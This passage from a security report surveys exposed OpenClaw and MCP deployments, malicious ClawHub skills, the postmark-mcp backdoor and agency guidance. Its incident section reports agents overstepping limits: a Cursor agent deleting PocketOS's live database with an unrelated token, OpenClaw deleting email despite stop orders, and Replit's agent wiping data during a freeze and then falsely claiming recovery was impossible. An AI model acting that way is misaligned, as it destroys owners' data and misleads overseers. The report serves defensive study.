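Some of the differences between counts reflect real changes in the number of instances. Censys observed growth from about 1,000 instances to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January, so counts taken a few days apart should differ. SecurityScorecard ran a public dashboard that updated every 15 minutes, so an article's total depended on when its writer checked the dashboard.

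The number of exposed machines found depends as much on how a search identifies the software as on when it is run. The January search looked for control pages titled Clawdbot or Moltbot, so it would have missed any copy that already displayed the name OpenClaw. The March search used Censys's own label for the software but covered only four ports, so it would have missed copies on other ports. According to CyberDesserts, some search methods find only programs that announce their own name, and two methods run on the same day can give totals that differ by a factor of 1,000.

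To measure a trend in exposure, someone would have to run the same search on the same scanner at two dates. CyberDesserts instead compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys's count of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. That comparison can't establish a fall, because the two companies scan differently. Censys's counts alone nearly tripled between January and March, but they came from different searches, so they don't establish a rise either.

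Duplicates raise the totals. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances shared 28,663 addresses, or 1.4 instances per address. Some people run several agents on one machine, but a scanner can also record one agent twice if it answers on two ports or under two names. Bitsight's total covers 13 days, so a cloud machine that received a new address in that time could count twice, and an agent that someone tried for an afternoon could count the same as one that ran throughout.

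The highest figure, 245,000, is the sum of the two May numbers that Cyera listed separately. Adding them counts twice every machine that both search engines found. If both lists were accurate, the true number would be between 180,000 and 245,000. It would be 180,000 if every machine on Shodan's list was also on ZoomEye's, and 245,000 if no machine was on both. But the lists may contain old records or false matches, and Cyera doesn't give the searches behind them. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* presents the two numbers as a range, from 65,000 to 180,000. This is a better way to use them, though the true number may still be outside that range.

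The evidence for February and March supports an estimate of tens of thousands of exposed instances. The larger totals may be right, but they were published with too little information to check them.

### Counting MCP servers

Scans of MCP servers have the same problems. An early scan by the security company Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Bitsight had counted roughly 1,000, but this included only servers without authorization controls. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* then found 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started looking for MCP only on 24 April and its scanners were still working through the internet, so adoption can't plausibly account for the whole two-thirds increase in eight days.

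The 12,520 services shared 8,758 addresses, one of which had 177 services. About 43% of the services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other. One family of 319 nearly identical servers seemed to belong to a single local-government project, with a different area code in each name. Another 9% of the services answered correctly but offered nothing.

Some of the exposed servers were probably decoys, fake systems that researchers put online to observe attackers. A server labeled as a company's production system appeared on 18 machines and offered database settings and what looked like secret keys, but Censys found that none of the data appeared genuine. A scan that checked only the names of tools and files would have counted 18 serious exposures.

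### Observed, reachable and exploitable

An instance is observed if a scanner's records contain a reply that matches the software's fingerprint. It is reachable if a stranger can connect to it now, and exploitable if the stranger can then obtain data or cause actions that the owner meant to prevent. News reports often give the number of observed instances but describe the consequences of exploitation.

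Most of the OpenClaw instances that Censys observed in January were reachable but required an access token before a visitor could see or do anything, while some had no such protection. MITRE (2026) records that a researcher had found hundreds of exposed control interfaces by 25 January and could get into some of them. Page titles don't show the versions and passwords that determine how many of the rest an attacker could have entered.

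Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the instances it observed as vulnerable, but linked only 1,493, under 4%, to known vulnerabilities and 549 to earlier breaches. The article doesn't explain the difference between the 63% and the 4%. A link to an earlier breach may mean only that the address was involved in one before the current instance used it, perhaps under a previous tenant of the same cloud machine.

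Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* measured the steps more directly. Wiz, a cloud security company, found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments in its data, and about one in six of those exposed at least one server, which makes about 13% of all the environments. Its researchers then connected to exposed servers without logging in:

| Result | Share of exposed servers |
|---|---|
| Listed all their tools to a stranger | about 70% |
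| Returned real data when called | about 42% |
| Gave access to a sensitive system | about 10% |

On these figures, seven in ten exposed servers returned a description of themselves to anyone who connected, but only about one in ten exposed something sensitive. Part of the gap comes from servers that are meant to be public. Wiz notes that many servers allow anonymous access by design, as a public weather server would. Among the servers that did expose something sensitive, one returned a named person's retirement balance without any login, and a small number gave out temporary keys to the company's cloud account.

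Wiz's percentages are a better guide to risk than a raw count, but they have limits. The researchers didn't call tools that write or delete, to avoid causing damage, so they don't know how many of those would have worked. The cloud environments in Wiz's data may also differ from the rest of the internet, so multiplying its 10% by the 21,000 servers Censys found would give only a rough guess. Censys found about 90 servers that advertise a tool for running commands, but it called no tools, so it didn't test whether the commands would run.

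Wiz and Censys also disagree about which version of the protocol the servers use. Wiz reports that nearly all of them use the original version, which predates MCP's authentication standard, while Censys found that only 8.3% do and 89.4% use the version from March 2025. The difference probably comes from the old handshake, in which the client proposes a version and the server accepts it if it can, so a server that supports both would be recorded under whichever version the scanner proposed. If so, neither company's figures measure how up to date the servers are, which weakens Wiz's suggestion that outdated versions help explain the missing logins.

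OX Security's numbers for the flaw in how host programs start local servers also mix observed, confirmed and apparently extrapolated counts. OX observed more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, but confirmed that the flaw was exploitable only on the six live platforms where it ran commands. Its figure of up to 200,000 appears to be an extrapolation, with about 28 unseen instances for each one observed, and OX's page gives no method for it. A scan couldn't count the rest, because a server that uses the stdio transport has no network address.

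An AI agent built by Trend Micro flagged 17,558 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source MCP projects on its first run. Flags from a first run are unconfirmed, and some of the projects may not be running anywhere.

An agent can also be exploitable without being exposed to the internet. The browser attacks that depthfirst and Oasis Security demonstrated reached OpenClaw instances that listened only on localhost, which no internet scan would have counted. Exposure does attract probes, though. On 31 March, the monitoring company GreyNoise recorded 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port and classified 3,282 of them as malicious, according to CyberDesserts. Other programs use the same port, so some of the probes may have been unrelated to OpenClaw.

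### Malicious skills and careless ones

Scans find agents that outsiders can reach, but users can also bring in harmful material themselves by installing skills from a registry. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and reported 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and similar tools. Their professional-looking instructions told the user to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. Another 29 listings had names close to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. Most of this is ordinary fraud adapted to a new marketplace. It relied on persuading someone to install a program, not on a weakness in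 the language model.

The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two had a backdoor hidden in working code for a prediction market, so a user who tried either one would have found that it worked as advertised. Another was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double its earlier count. The registry had grown faster, to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. That share is uncertain because Koi had reported its first findings to ClawHub for removal, and the 824 may include skills that were no longer available. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's higher estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the registry's first few weeks were malicious.

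These percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing malware. An attacker can upload dozens of near-copies with little effort, and many ClawHavoc skills differed only in a few random characters at the end of their names. Koi doesn't report how many people installed them. If most users chose well-known skills, their risk was much lower than 12%, but someone searching for a free cryptocurrency tool may have faced a higher risk.

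Carelessly written skills are a separate problem. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk found that 283 of the 3,984 skills it examined (7.1%) exposed passwords or access keys in the model's input. Their authors may have meant no harm. With a remote model, the password goes to the model's provider, and a later prompt injection could make the agent reveal it. The author can fix such a skill, but anyone who has run a malicious one has to remove it and assume their passwords are stolen.

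The 7.1% can't be added to Koi's 12%, because Snyk and Koi examined different but possibly overlapping sets of skills. ClawHavoc also complicates Stein's suggestion of tracking skills to learn what people use agents for. A government that counted ClawHub's listings in early February would have seen what looked like a sudden interest in cryptocurrency wallets, but one group of criminals had posted many of the listings.

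## What incident reports show

Koi's audit of ClawHub counted malicious skills but couldn't show who had installed them or what those users lost. Incident reports trace a loss back to its cause. They describe what happened to people who weren't running a security test, though most come from a victim who blames a vendor, the vendor itself, or a security company with a product to sell, all of whom have an interest in the story.

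Some losses come from mistakes, in which the agent does damage while carrying out its owner's task, and others come from attacks. Mistakes and attacks require different protections. Keeping strangers' text away from the agent would not have prevented any of the three mistakes described here, and the two attacks would have succeeded even with a more careful model.

Researchers staged two of the best-known MCP leaks as demonstrations, so no outsider lost anything. In spring 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious MCP server could get an agent to send out a user's WhatsApp messages, and that text planted in a public GitHub project could get an agent to publish data from private ones. The browser attacks that depthfirst and Oasis Security carried out on OpenClaw were also demonstrations.

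The losses below date from July 2025 to April 2026, before OpenClaw 2.0 and the current version of MCP.

### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, which survives as Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

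1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway one deletion request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

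Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation of 27 April and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". The harm was therefore limited to a chaotic weekend and the cleanup that followed.

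Crane and Railway agree on the request and on where the agent found the token, but not on how much choice PocketOS had over the token's permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and says this one had the widest scope available, but concedes that the setup page didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to have been wrong about the scopes. But none of the stored tokens on Abdelwahab's list is limited to one kind of action, so even the narrowest one that could manage the live site's domains might also have been able to delete its database.

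They also disagree about the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, said the deletion had wiped them because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab said the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster recovery copies at another site. The recovery supports Railway on this point. Still, for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell its customer whether recovery was possible.

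Crane put great weight on what he called the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had violated every principle it was given. The confession is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation for the person asking. The agent also said it had broken a rule on destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, but a request to delete a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command.

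Railway's MCP server was not involved in the incident, but Crane warned customers against connecting it to live systems. Abdelwahab recommended it because its tokens are short-lived and aren't stored on disk, and wrote that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". Those tools restrict an agent only while it uses the server. An agent that can run commands and finds a powerful token in a file can bypass the server, just as `psql` bypassed the billing server in the earlier example.

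### OpenClaw and the Meta researcher's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini with access to her email. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to look at her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

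According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw began deleting email from the inbox of Yue, the director. She twice told it to stop, in different words, but it continued until she ran to the Mac and ended its processes. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which is a message containing only the word "stop". A longer message may simply be more text for the model to interpret.

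Yue said that the real inbox had triggered compaction. When a long session nearly fills the model's input, the agent replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version, which in this case left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored two orders she had just given. Yue wasn't sure it was the full explanation either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in OpenClaw's files, but might have missed something.

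Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost, although all of them rely on her own posts. Windows Central reports hundreds, and Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports more than 200. In March, a speaker at the Mobile World Congress said the agent had deleted "her entire inbox", as Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. The headline of the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says only that the agent "tried to delete" emails. None of these accounts establishes whether she recovered them. Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so she may have.

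### Replit's shared database

The third case is older and involves a hosted agent. It ran on the servers of Replit, whose product lets people build apps by describing them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had been building an app this way for nine days. According to SaaStr, the preview and live versions of the app shared one database, which nobody on the project had expected.

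Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capitals. After database queries came back empty, the agent ran a command that deleted the live data: 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. Lemkin made this public in social media posts, on which Fortune (2025) and others based their reports.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered, which was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr calls the false statement deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made up an answer. Either way, the owner of a damaged system shouldn't rely on the agent that damaged it to say what can be recovered.

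Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Gizmodo says that Lemkin did, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Replit did and that the incident was not a catastrophic software failure. Both accounts of the recovery could be right if Lemkin used Replit's rollback.

NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. The company began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, and limited the agent to the development database by default. Because Replit runs the service, it could plan to move existing apps to this setup without their owners doing anything.

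### Written rules and enforced limits

In all three cases, the owner had written rules for the agent but left it with the power to break them.

| | PocketOS | Yue's inbox | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | No destructive git commands unless asked, plus the project's own safety rules | Suggest, but don't act until told | Change nothing during the freeze |
| Power the agent still had | A token that could delete the live database | Permission to delete email | A connection to the live database |
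| Limit that would have prevented the loss | A token that can't delete volumes | Read-only access to the mailbox | A separate database for development |
| Who could have set it | Mainly Railway | Yue | Replit |

The incidents differ most in the last row. Yue wanted suggestions, which an agent with read-only access to her mail could have made. According to SaaStr, Lemkin couldn't have enforced a freeze on Replit, and the new planning-only mode still doesn't truly enforce one. PocketOS falls in between because its staff could have kept the token off that machine but didn't know how much access it gave.

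Written rules have some effect. Yue's had worked for weeks, and in the earlier tests of OpenClaw, written safety notes cut some attacks by more than half. But a rule that usually works gives its owner the confidence to grant more access. Yue herself blamed overconfidence after the success with her test inbox.

Replit and Railway responded with safeguards that don't depend on the agent's judgment. Replit separated the databases, and Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours so that the customer can undo it, as its website already did. OpenClaw responded to Yue's complaint by writing a rule into its memory file to show its plan and get approval first. The file survives compaction, which the chat message evidently didn't, but the model may still fail to follow the rule.

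A delay like Railway's is especially useful because Railway doesn't have to work out whether a request is a mistake. The delay protects only against destruction, though, and can't undo an email that has already reached a stranger.

### Ordinary malware takes OpenClaw's files

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, browser data and other valuable data from a computer. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, which tracks infostealers, reported that one had taken the OpenClaw files from a victim's machine, and it published screenshots of them. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack*, the researchers believed the malware was a variant of Vidar, a known infostealer.

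Despite that headline, the malware wasn't looking for OpenClaw in particular. It swept up files and folders whose names suggested secrets, and OpenClaw's folder was among them. The thief got:

- the settings file, with the owner's email address and the Gateway's access token;
- the private key that identifies the owner's device to OpenClaw;
- the personality, rules and memory files.

The agent did not cause the theft and may not have been running. The malware ran on the owner's computer and could read its files, so a sandbox around the agent's commands would not have prevented the theft. But OpenClaw made the theft more valuable by keeping so much data in one folder. Hudson Rock infers from the agent's instructions that the memory files likely contained private messages and records of daily activities.

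Hudson Rock describes what a thief could do with the files but doesn't say whether anyone misused them, how the machine became infected, or whether the owner found out. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the stolen token would let an outsider connect to the agent only if its port was exposed to the internet. The owner could replace the token and the key, but could not take back whatever was in the memory files. Hudson Rock expected criminals to write modules specifically for OpenClaw, but one infected machine is not enough evidence to tell whether they have.

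### The backdoor in postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service that companies use to send emails such as invoices and password resets, published an MCP server on GitHub. Someone else copied the code and put it on the package site npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16 of the copy, from 17 September 2025, added a line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

Koi discovered the backdoor and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. OSV's public record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that the package turned malicious in that version. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its own server on npm. Koi contacted the publisher but got no reply, and the package soon disappeared.

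The agent called the tool with a recipient, a subject and a message, and the server's code then added the hidden recipient. The server already had the user's Postmark token and the text of each email, so it didn't have to mislead the model. The attack was therefore neither prompt injection nor tool poisoning. A developer who carefully read every approval prompt would have seen nothing wrong, and a host's check for changed tool descriptions would also have missed the added recipient.

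There is good evidence for the attack itself but very little for its scale. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day reached the attacker. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, with 10 to 50 emails a day for each. Koi calls this a "guestimate". ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads before removal, which would include the clean versions and any automated downloads. None of these accounts names a victim.

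Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) shows that the first version of postmark-mcp appeared on 15 September, two days before the backdoor. The publisher had little time to earn anyone's trust and probably relied on Postmark's name instead. These dates don't fit Koi's story of betrayed trust, which describes a tool that worked flawlessly for 15 versions and could have been legitimate for months.

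Removing the package from npm didn't remove it from computers that already had it. Postmark told users to uninstall it, check their email logs, and consider replacing any passwords or keys sent by email. Uninstalling the package couldn't recover messages that had already been copied.

Someone has since used the same trick with a database server. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), published in June, describes an npm package that imitated the official MCP server for PostgreSQL and sent information about the computer to an outsider as soon as someone installed it. The record lists no victims. A developer setting up something like the billing server could have installed the imitation by leaving out part of the official package's name.

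### Moltbook, a failure on the other side

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, became famous within days at the end of January 2026. Its founder said he had left all the coding to AI. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that anyone could read and change the site's whole database. Wiz's researchers discovered this while browsing the site as ordinary visitors.

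Moltbook used a database hosted by Supabase, and its pages contained a key that Supabase intends to be public. Publishing the key is safe if the database also has rules limiting which rows each visitor can see, but Moltbook hadn't set any. The exposed data included 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each, so the number of tokens greatly overstates the number of people affected.

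Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the last repair was in place a little over three hours later. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently. The exposure was serious, but Wiz doesn't report finding any theft, and it deleted the data it had accessed.

The fault was in Moltbook, the connected service, and exploiting it required no weakness in OpenClaw or any other local agent. A user's sandbox wouldn't have protected an email address stored on Moltbook. The tokens let an outsider impersonate an agent on Moltbook, which is different from controlling the computer it ran on. An outsider could also have rewritten posts that thousands of agents would read, exposing an unusually large number of them to a prompt injection. Wiz changed one post to confirm that posts could be rewritten.

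Some of the private messages also contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys. Moltbook exposed the messages, but the senders had put the keys in them. It is unclear whether those senders were agents or people, since the site could not tell them apart.

### Which incidents become known

Ahmed noted that Yue's post about her inbox had close to 10 million views by early March, and Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* reported that the PocketOS story also went viral. Both stories were frightening, and in both the agent apologised afterwards. Yue's job made hers more striking. All three people who reported the mistakes were comfortable posting in public, and someone with the same problem and no audience might only have written to customer support.

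In a thread on Railway's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asks for any copy of a database volume from before the evening of 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replies that deletions through the API are immediate and permanent. But PocketOS, whose post went viral, got back data deleted through the same kind of request. The two cases may have differed technically, and it is unclear from the thread who or what deleted the customer's volume.

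Thefts are harder to notice than deletions. A missing database can stop a business within minutes, but users of postmark-mcp saw their emails arrive as normal, and the owner of the stolen OpenClaw files still had them. Thefts usually become public when a security company finds them, so which thefts the public hears about depends partly on where those companies look. They routinely scan npm for malicious packages, but they cannot scan private mailboxes for messages that an agent should not have sent. The absence of prompt injection from the two attacks above is therefore poor evidence that it is rare.

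Incident databases carry over these gaps, and sometimes early errors too. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss". That matched Crane's first account, but the entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery.

Crane also listed earlier cases in which Cursor's agent had deleted things against instructions, and concluded that "the pattern is clear". After one of these cases, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. Such a list can show that a failure keeps happening but not how often, because people don't report the sessions in which the agent deleted nothing, and no company publishes the number of those sessions.

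Estimates of how often agents cause harm depend heavily on two missing figures, the total hours of use and the share of incidents that become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people each use an agent for two hours a day, or 73 million hours a year, and that ten serious deletions become public in that year. If there are no others, one happens every 7.3 million hours. If only one in a thousand becomes public, one happens every 7,300 hours, or about once every ten years per user. The number of reports would also double if twice as many people used agents, even if the agents were no more dangerous.

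## What standards bodies and security agencies ask for

Standards bodies and security agencies have had to write rules and advice for agents without knowing how often agents do serious harm. They write mostly for readers with a security team, although several governments have also published advice for individual OpenClaw users.

### Who writes MCP's rules

A change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) begins as a public document called a Specification Enhancement Proposal. The proposal needs a sponsor, and later a working implementation, before it can become final. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Under MCP's governance rules, the Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers.

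Maintainer seats belong to individuals, so someone who changes jobs can keep the role. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance proposal lists preventing capture by any single organisation as one reason for this. Anthropic still has a lot of influence in practice. David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP there, is a Lead Maintainer, and Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026) announced in April that Den Delimarsky, an Anthropic employee, would join him in that role.

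The maintainers decide what the Model Context Protocol contains, and the Linux Foundation has formal power mainly over the governance rules. According to the protocol's governance page, amending those rules requires at least five days for comments, a recorded vote of the Core Maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company.

A standards-track proposal also needs a matching conformance test, which checks that software behaves as the specification describes, before it can become final. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this rule and a new deprecation policy, which gives developers at least twelve months between a feature's deprecation and its removal. They also get either instructions for replacing the feature or an explicit statement that they don't need any. Previously, breaking changes could arrive without warning. Large implementers also wanted a way to remove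 old features. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the policy, they told a maintainers' meeting in March 2026 that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

Because of the twelve months, sampling and its prompt-injection risk have to stay in the protocol until at least July 2027. The policy also doesn't cover registries, so it sets no deadline for a registry to remove a dangerous server.

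### What the maintainers can compel

The maintainers can define what makes a server compliant, but they can't make developers comply. If a hobbyist publishes an MCP server for controlling home lights and leaves out the `Origin` check that the specification requires, other people's clients can still connect to it and use its tools. The hobbyist has no contract with the maintainers, and nobody has to inspect the code before it goes online.

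The maintainers' influence comes largely from the official software kits. If a kit makes the `Origin` check by default, a developer who has never read the specification still gets it. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that all four top-tier kits supported the July version on its release day. The Model Context Protocol blog has since announced that the Ruby kit joined the top tier with a 100% pass rate on the conformance tests. But a kit can pass every test and still start whatever command a product's settings contain, behaviour that OX Security and Anthropic disagree about.

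The makers of popular clients could be stricter than the maintainers and refuse to connect to servers that break a rule. A developer whose server stopped working in Claude would have a strong reason to fix it. But a client can test only what it can observe from outside, such as whether a server requires a login. It can't check whether the server keeps proper logs.

### The NSA's criticisms of MCP

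The NSA (2026) published guidance on MCP on 20 May, advising organisations to proceed with caution. Its main complaint is that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. The NSA compares MCP to early web protocols, whose flexible specifications also left much of the safety to implementers.

The NSA objects that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with a login often don't distinguish between permissions to read, create, change and delete. Wiz's scan of exposed servers partly supports the first point.

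The NSA is concerned that a server the user already trusts can often change without new approval. The change could be a malicious rug pull, but a server whose developers keep making small improvements might also eventually start using sensitive data without anyone having reviewed the change.

The NSA also criticises the lack of mandatory rules for expiring and revoking access tokens, because without them a stolen token may work for a long time. The NSA bases part of this argument on Maloyan and Namiot's paper, so it isn't fully independent support for their view. The NSA also says that many implementations log little or nothing, which makes incidents hard to investigate.

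The NSA worked from the November 2025 version of MCP. The July revision, published ten weeks later, overtook some of the criticisms but not others:

| NSA's criticism | Since the July revision |
|---|---|
| The protocol doesn't tie a session to a user | Overtaken, because the protocol no longer has sessions, but login is still optional |
| An attacker can hijack a session | Overtaken in the new version, but a careless server may accept a stolen handle |
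| Servers can send requests to clients | Mostly overtaken, because a server can now ask for input only in reply to a client's request |
| A trusted server can change without new approval | Stands |
| Tokens have no required expiry or revocation | Stands |
| A repeated message may repeat an action | Stands |
| Nobody has to keep an audit log | Stands |

Servers running an older version still have the old problems. The July revision improved how clients obtain and store credentials. For example, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a client must not reuse credentials issued by one authorization server with another. But neither this rule nor the new identity check limits how long a stolen token works.

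Deprecating MCP's Logging feature does not remove an audit trail, because the feature never provided one. OpenTelemetry is better suited to tracing a request through several programs, but someone has to set it up.

### What the NSA recommends

The NSA recommends that anyone who runs MCP servers choose projects with active maintainers, since many popular servers no longer have them, and give each server access only to the files and networks it needs. It also recommends checking a tool's inputs against the expected range and context as well as the schema. For the billing server, this could mean rejecting a request for ten years of renewals when the task concerns one week.

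Other recommendations need more equipment and staff. An organisation should separate tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, filter outgoing connections, log every call with its inputs and the identities involved, and regularly scan its network for unapproved MCP servers.

The NSA also suggests adding cryptographic signatures and expiry times to MCP messages. These would help against somebody who alters or resends a message, but not against prompt injection, because a misled agent would send its harmful request with a valid signature.

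The NSA advises always preferring a local MCP server for private data. This keeps the data from a remote server's operator, but a local server can still leak it, as postmark-mcp did. An outgoing filter that allowed connections to Postmark would probably have missed that leak, because the backdoor sent its hidden copies through Postmark itself.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) released broader guidance on agents, as CISA (2026) announced. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the risks into five categories:

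- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over one minor tool used by a purchasing agent and can then change contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration:** the system has a weak setup, such as checking a permission once at startup and never again.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. One told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
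- **Structural:** a fault spreads between connected agents and tools, for example when one agent accepts another's invented answer as true.
- **Accountability:** long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to tell what caused an action.

A single incident can fit several categories. The PocketOS deletion, for example, involved privilege, behaviour and accountability. The list is more useful for checking a planned system than for sorting incidents.

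The agencies advise giving an agent the minimum access for its task, using short-lived credentials for important actions, and checking permission at each request. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the billing example, which involves customers' payment records, and even using OpenClaw to watch a mailbox for school emails. The same document also describes controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring agreement from several agents and a person, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

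The agencies wrote the guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, but the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has since applied it to a personal assistant. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports a case from August in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. ASD cited the case as an example of the behaviour risk. Allowing the assistant to change only its user's bookings would have protected the other customer, but only the gym or its software supplier could have enforced that limit.

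### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose work on identity is especially relevant to local agents. When OpenClaw queried the billing database through `psql`, PostgreSQL recorded the query under the developer's name. If the agent had its own identity linked to the developer's, the database could log the agent's queries separately and give it narrower permissions.

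*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could identify and authorize software and AI agents with existing standards, including MCP and OAuth. Booth and colleagues ask basic questions, such as how to give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. They limit the first stage to companies, where staff have more control over the agents and the systems the agents use. Later stages could cover individuals' agents.

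The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November 2026, the project had published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but not the planned practice guide. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses where the February paper said AI.)

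NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* is more direct about local agents. In it, Fisher and Galluzzo criticise the common practice of running an agent under the user's own account, because the agent can then impersonate the user. They recommend a sandbox. They also warn that too many approval requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking, which fits Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command.

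They also recommend tokens that work only with a secret key held by the program that received them, so a thief who copied a token from a log couldn't use it. This would help less against the infostealer that took an OpenClaw user's files, since it copied a private key along with the access token. To protect against such malware, the key would have to be stored where it can't easily be copied, such as in a security chip.

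Fisher and Galluzzo say that standards for linking an agent's credentials to its user are still at an early stage for consumers. They expect people to keep giving agents their passwords unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path".

### National warnings about OpenClaw

Several national authorities have warned about OpenClaw by name. On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned of major security risks in OpenClaw and similar agents. China's industry ministry said it had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, according to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks*. On 10 March, China's national computer emergency response centre warned that OpenClaw's default settings were weak, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026).

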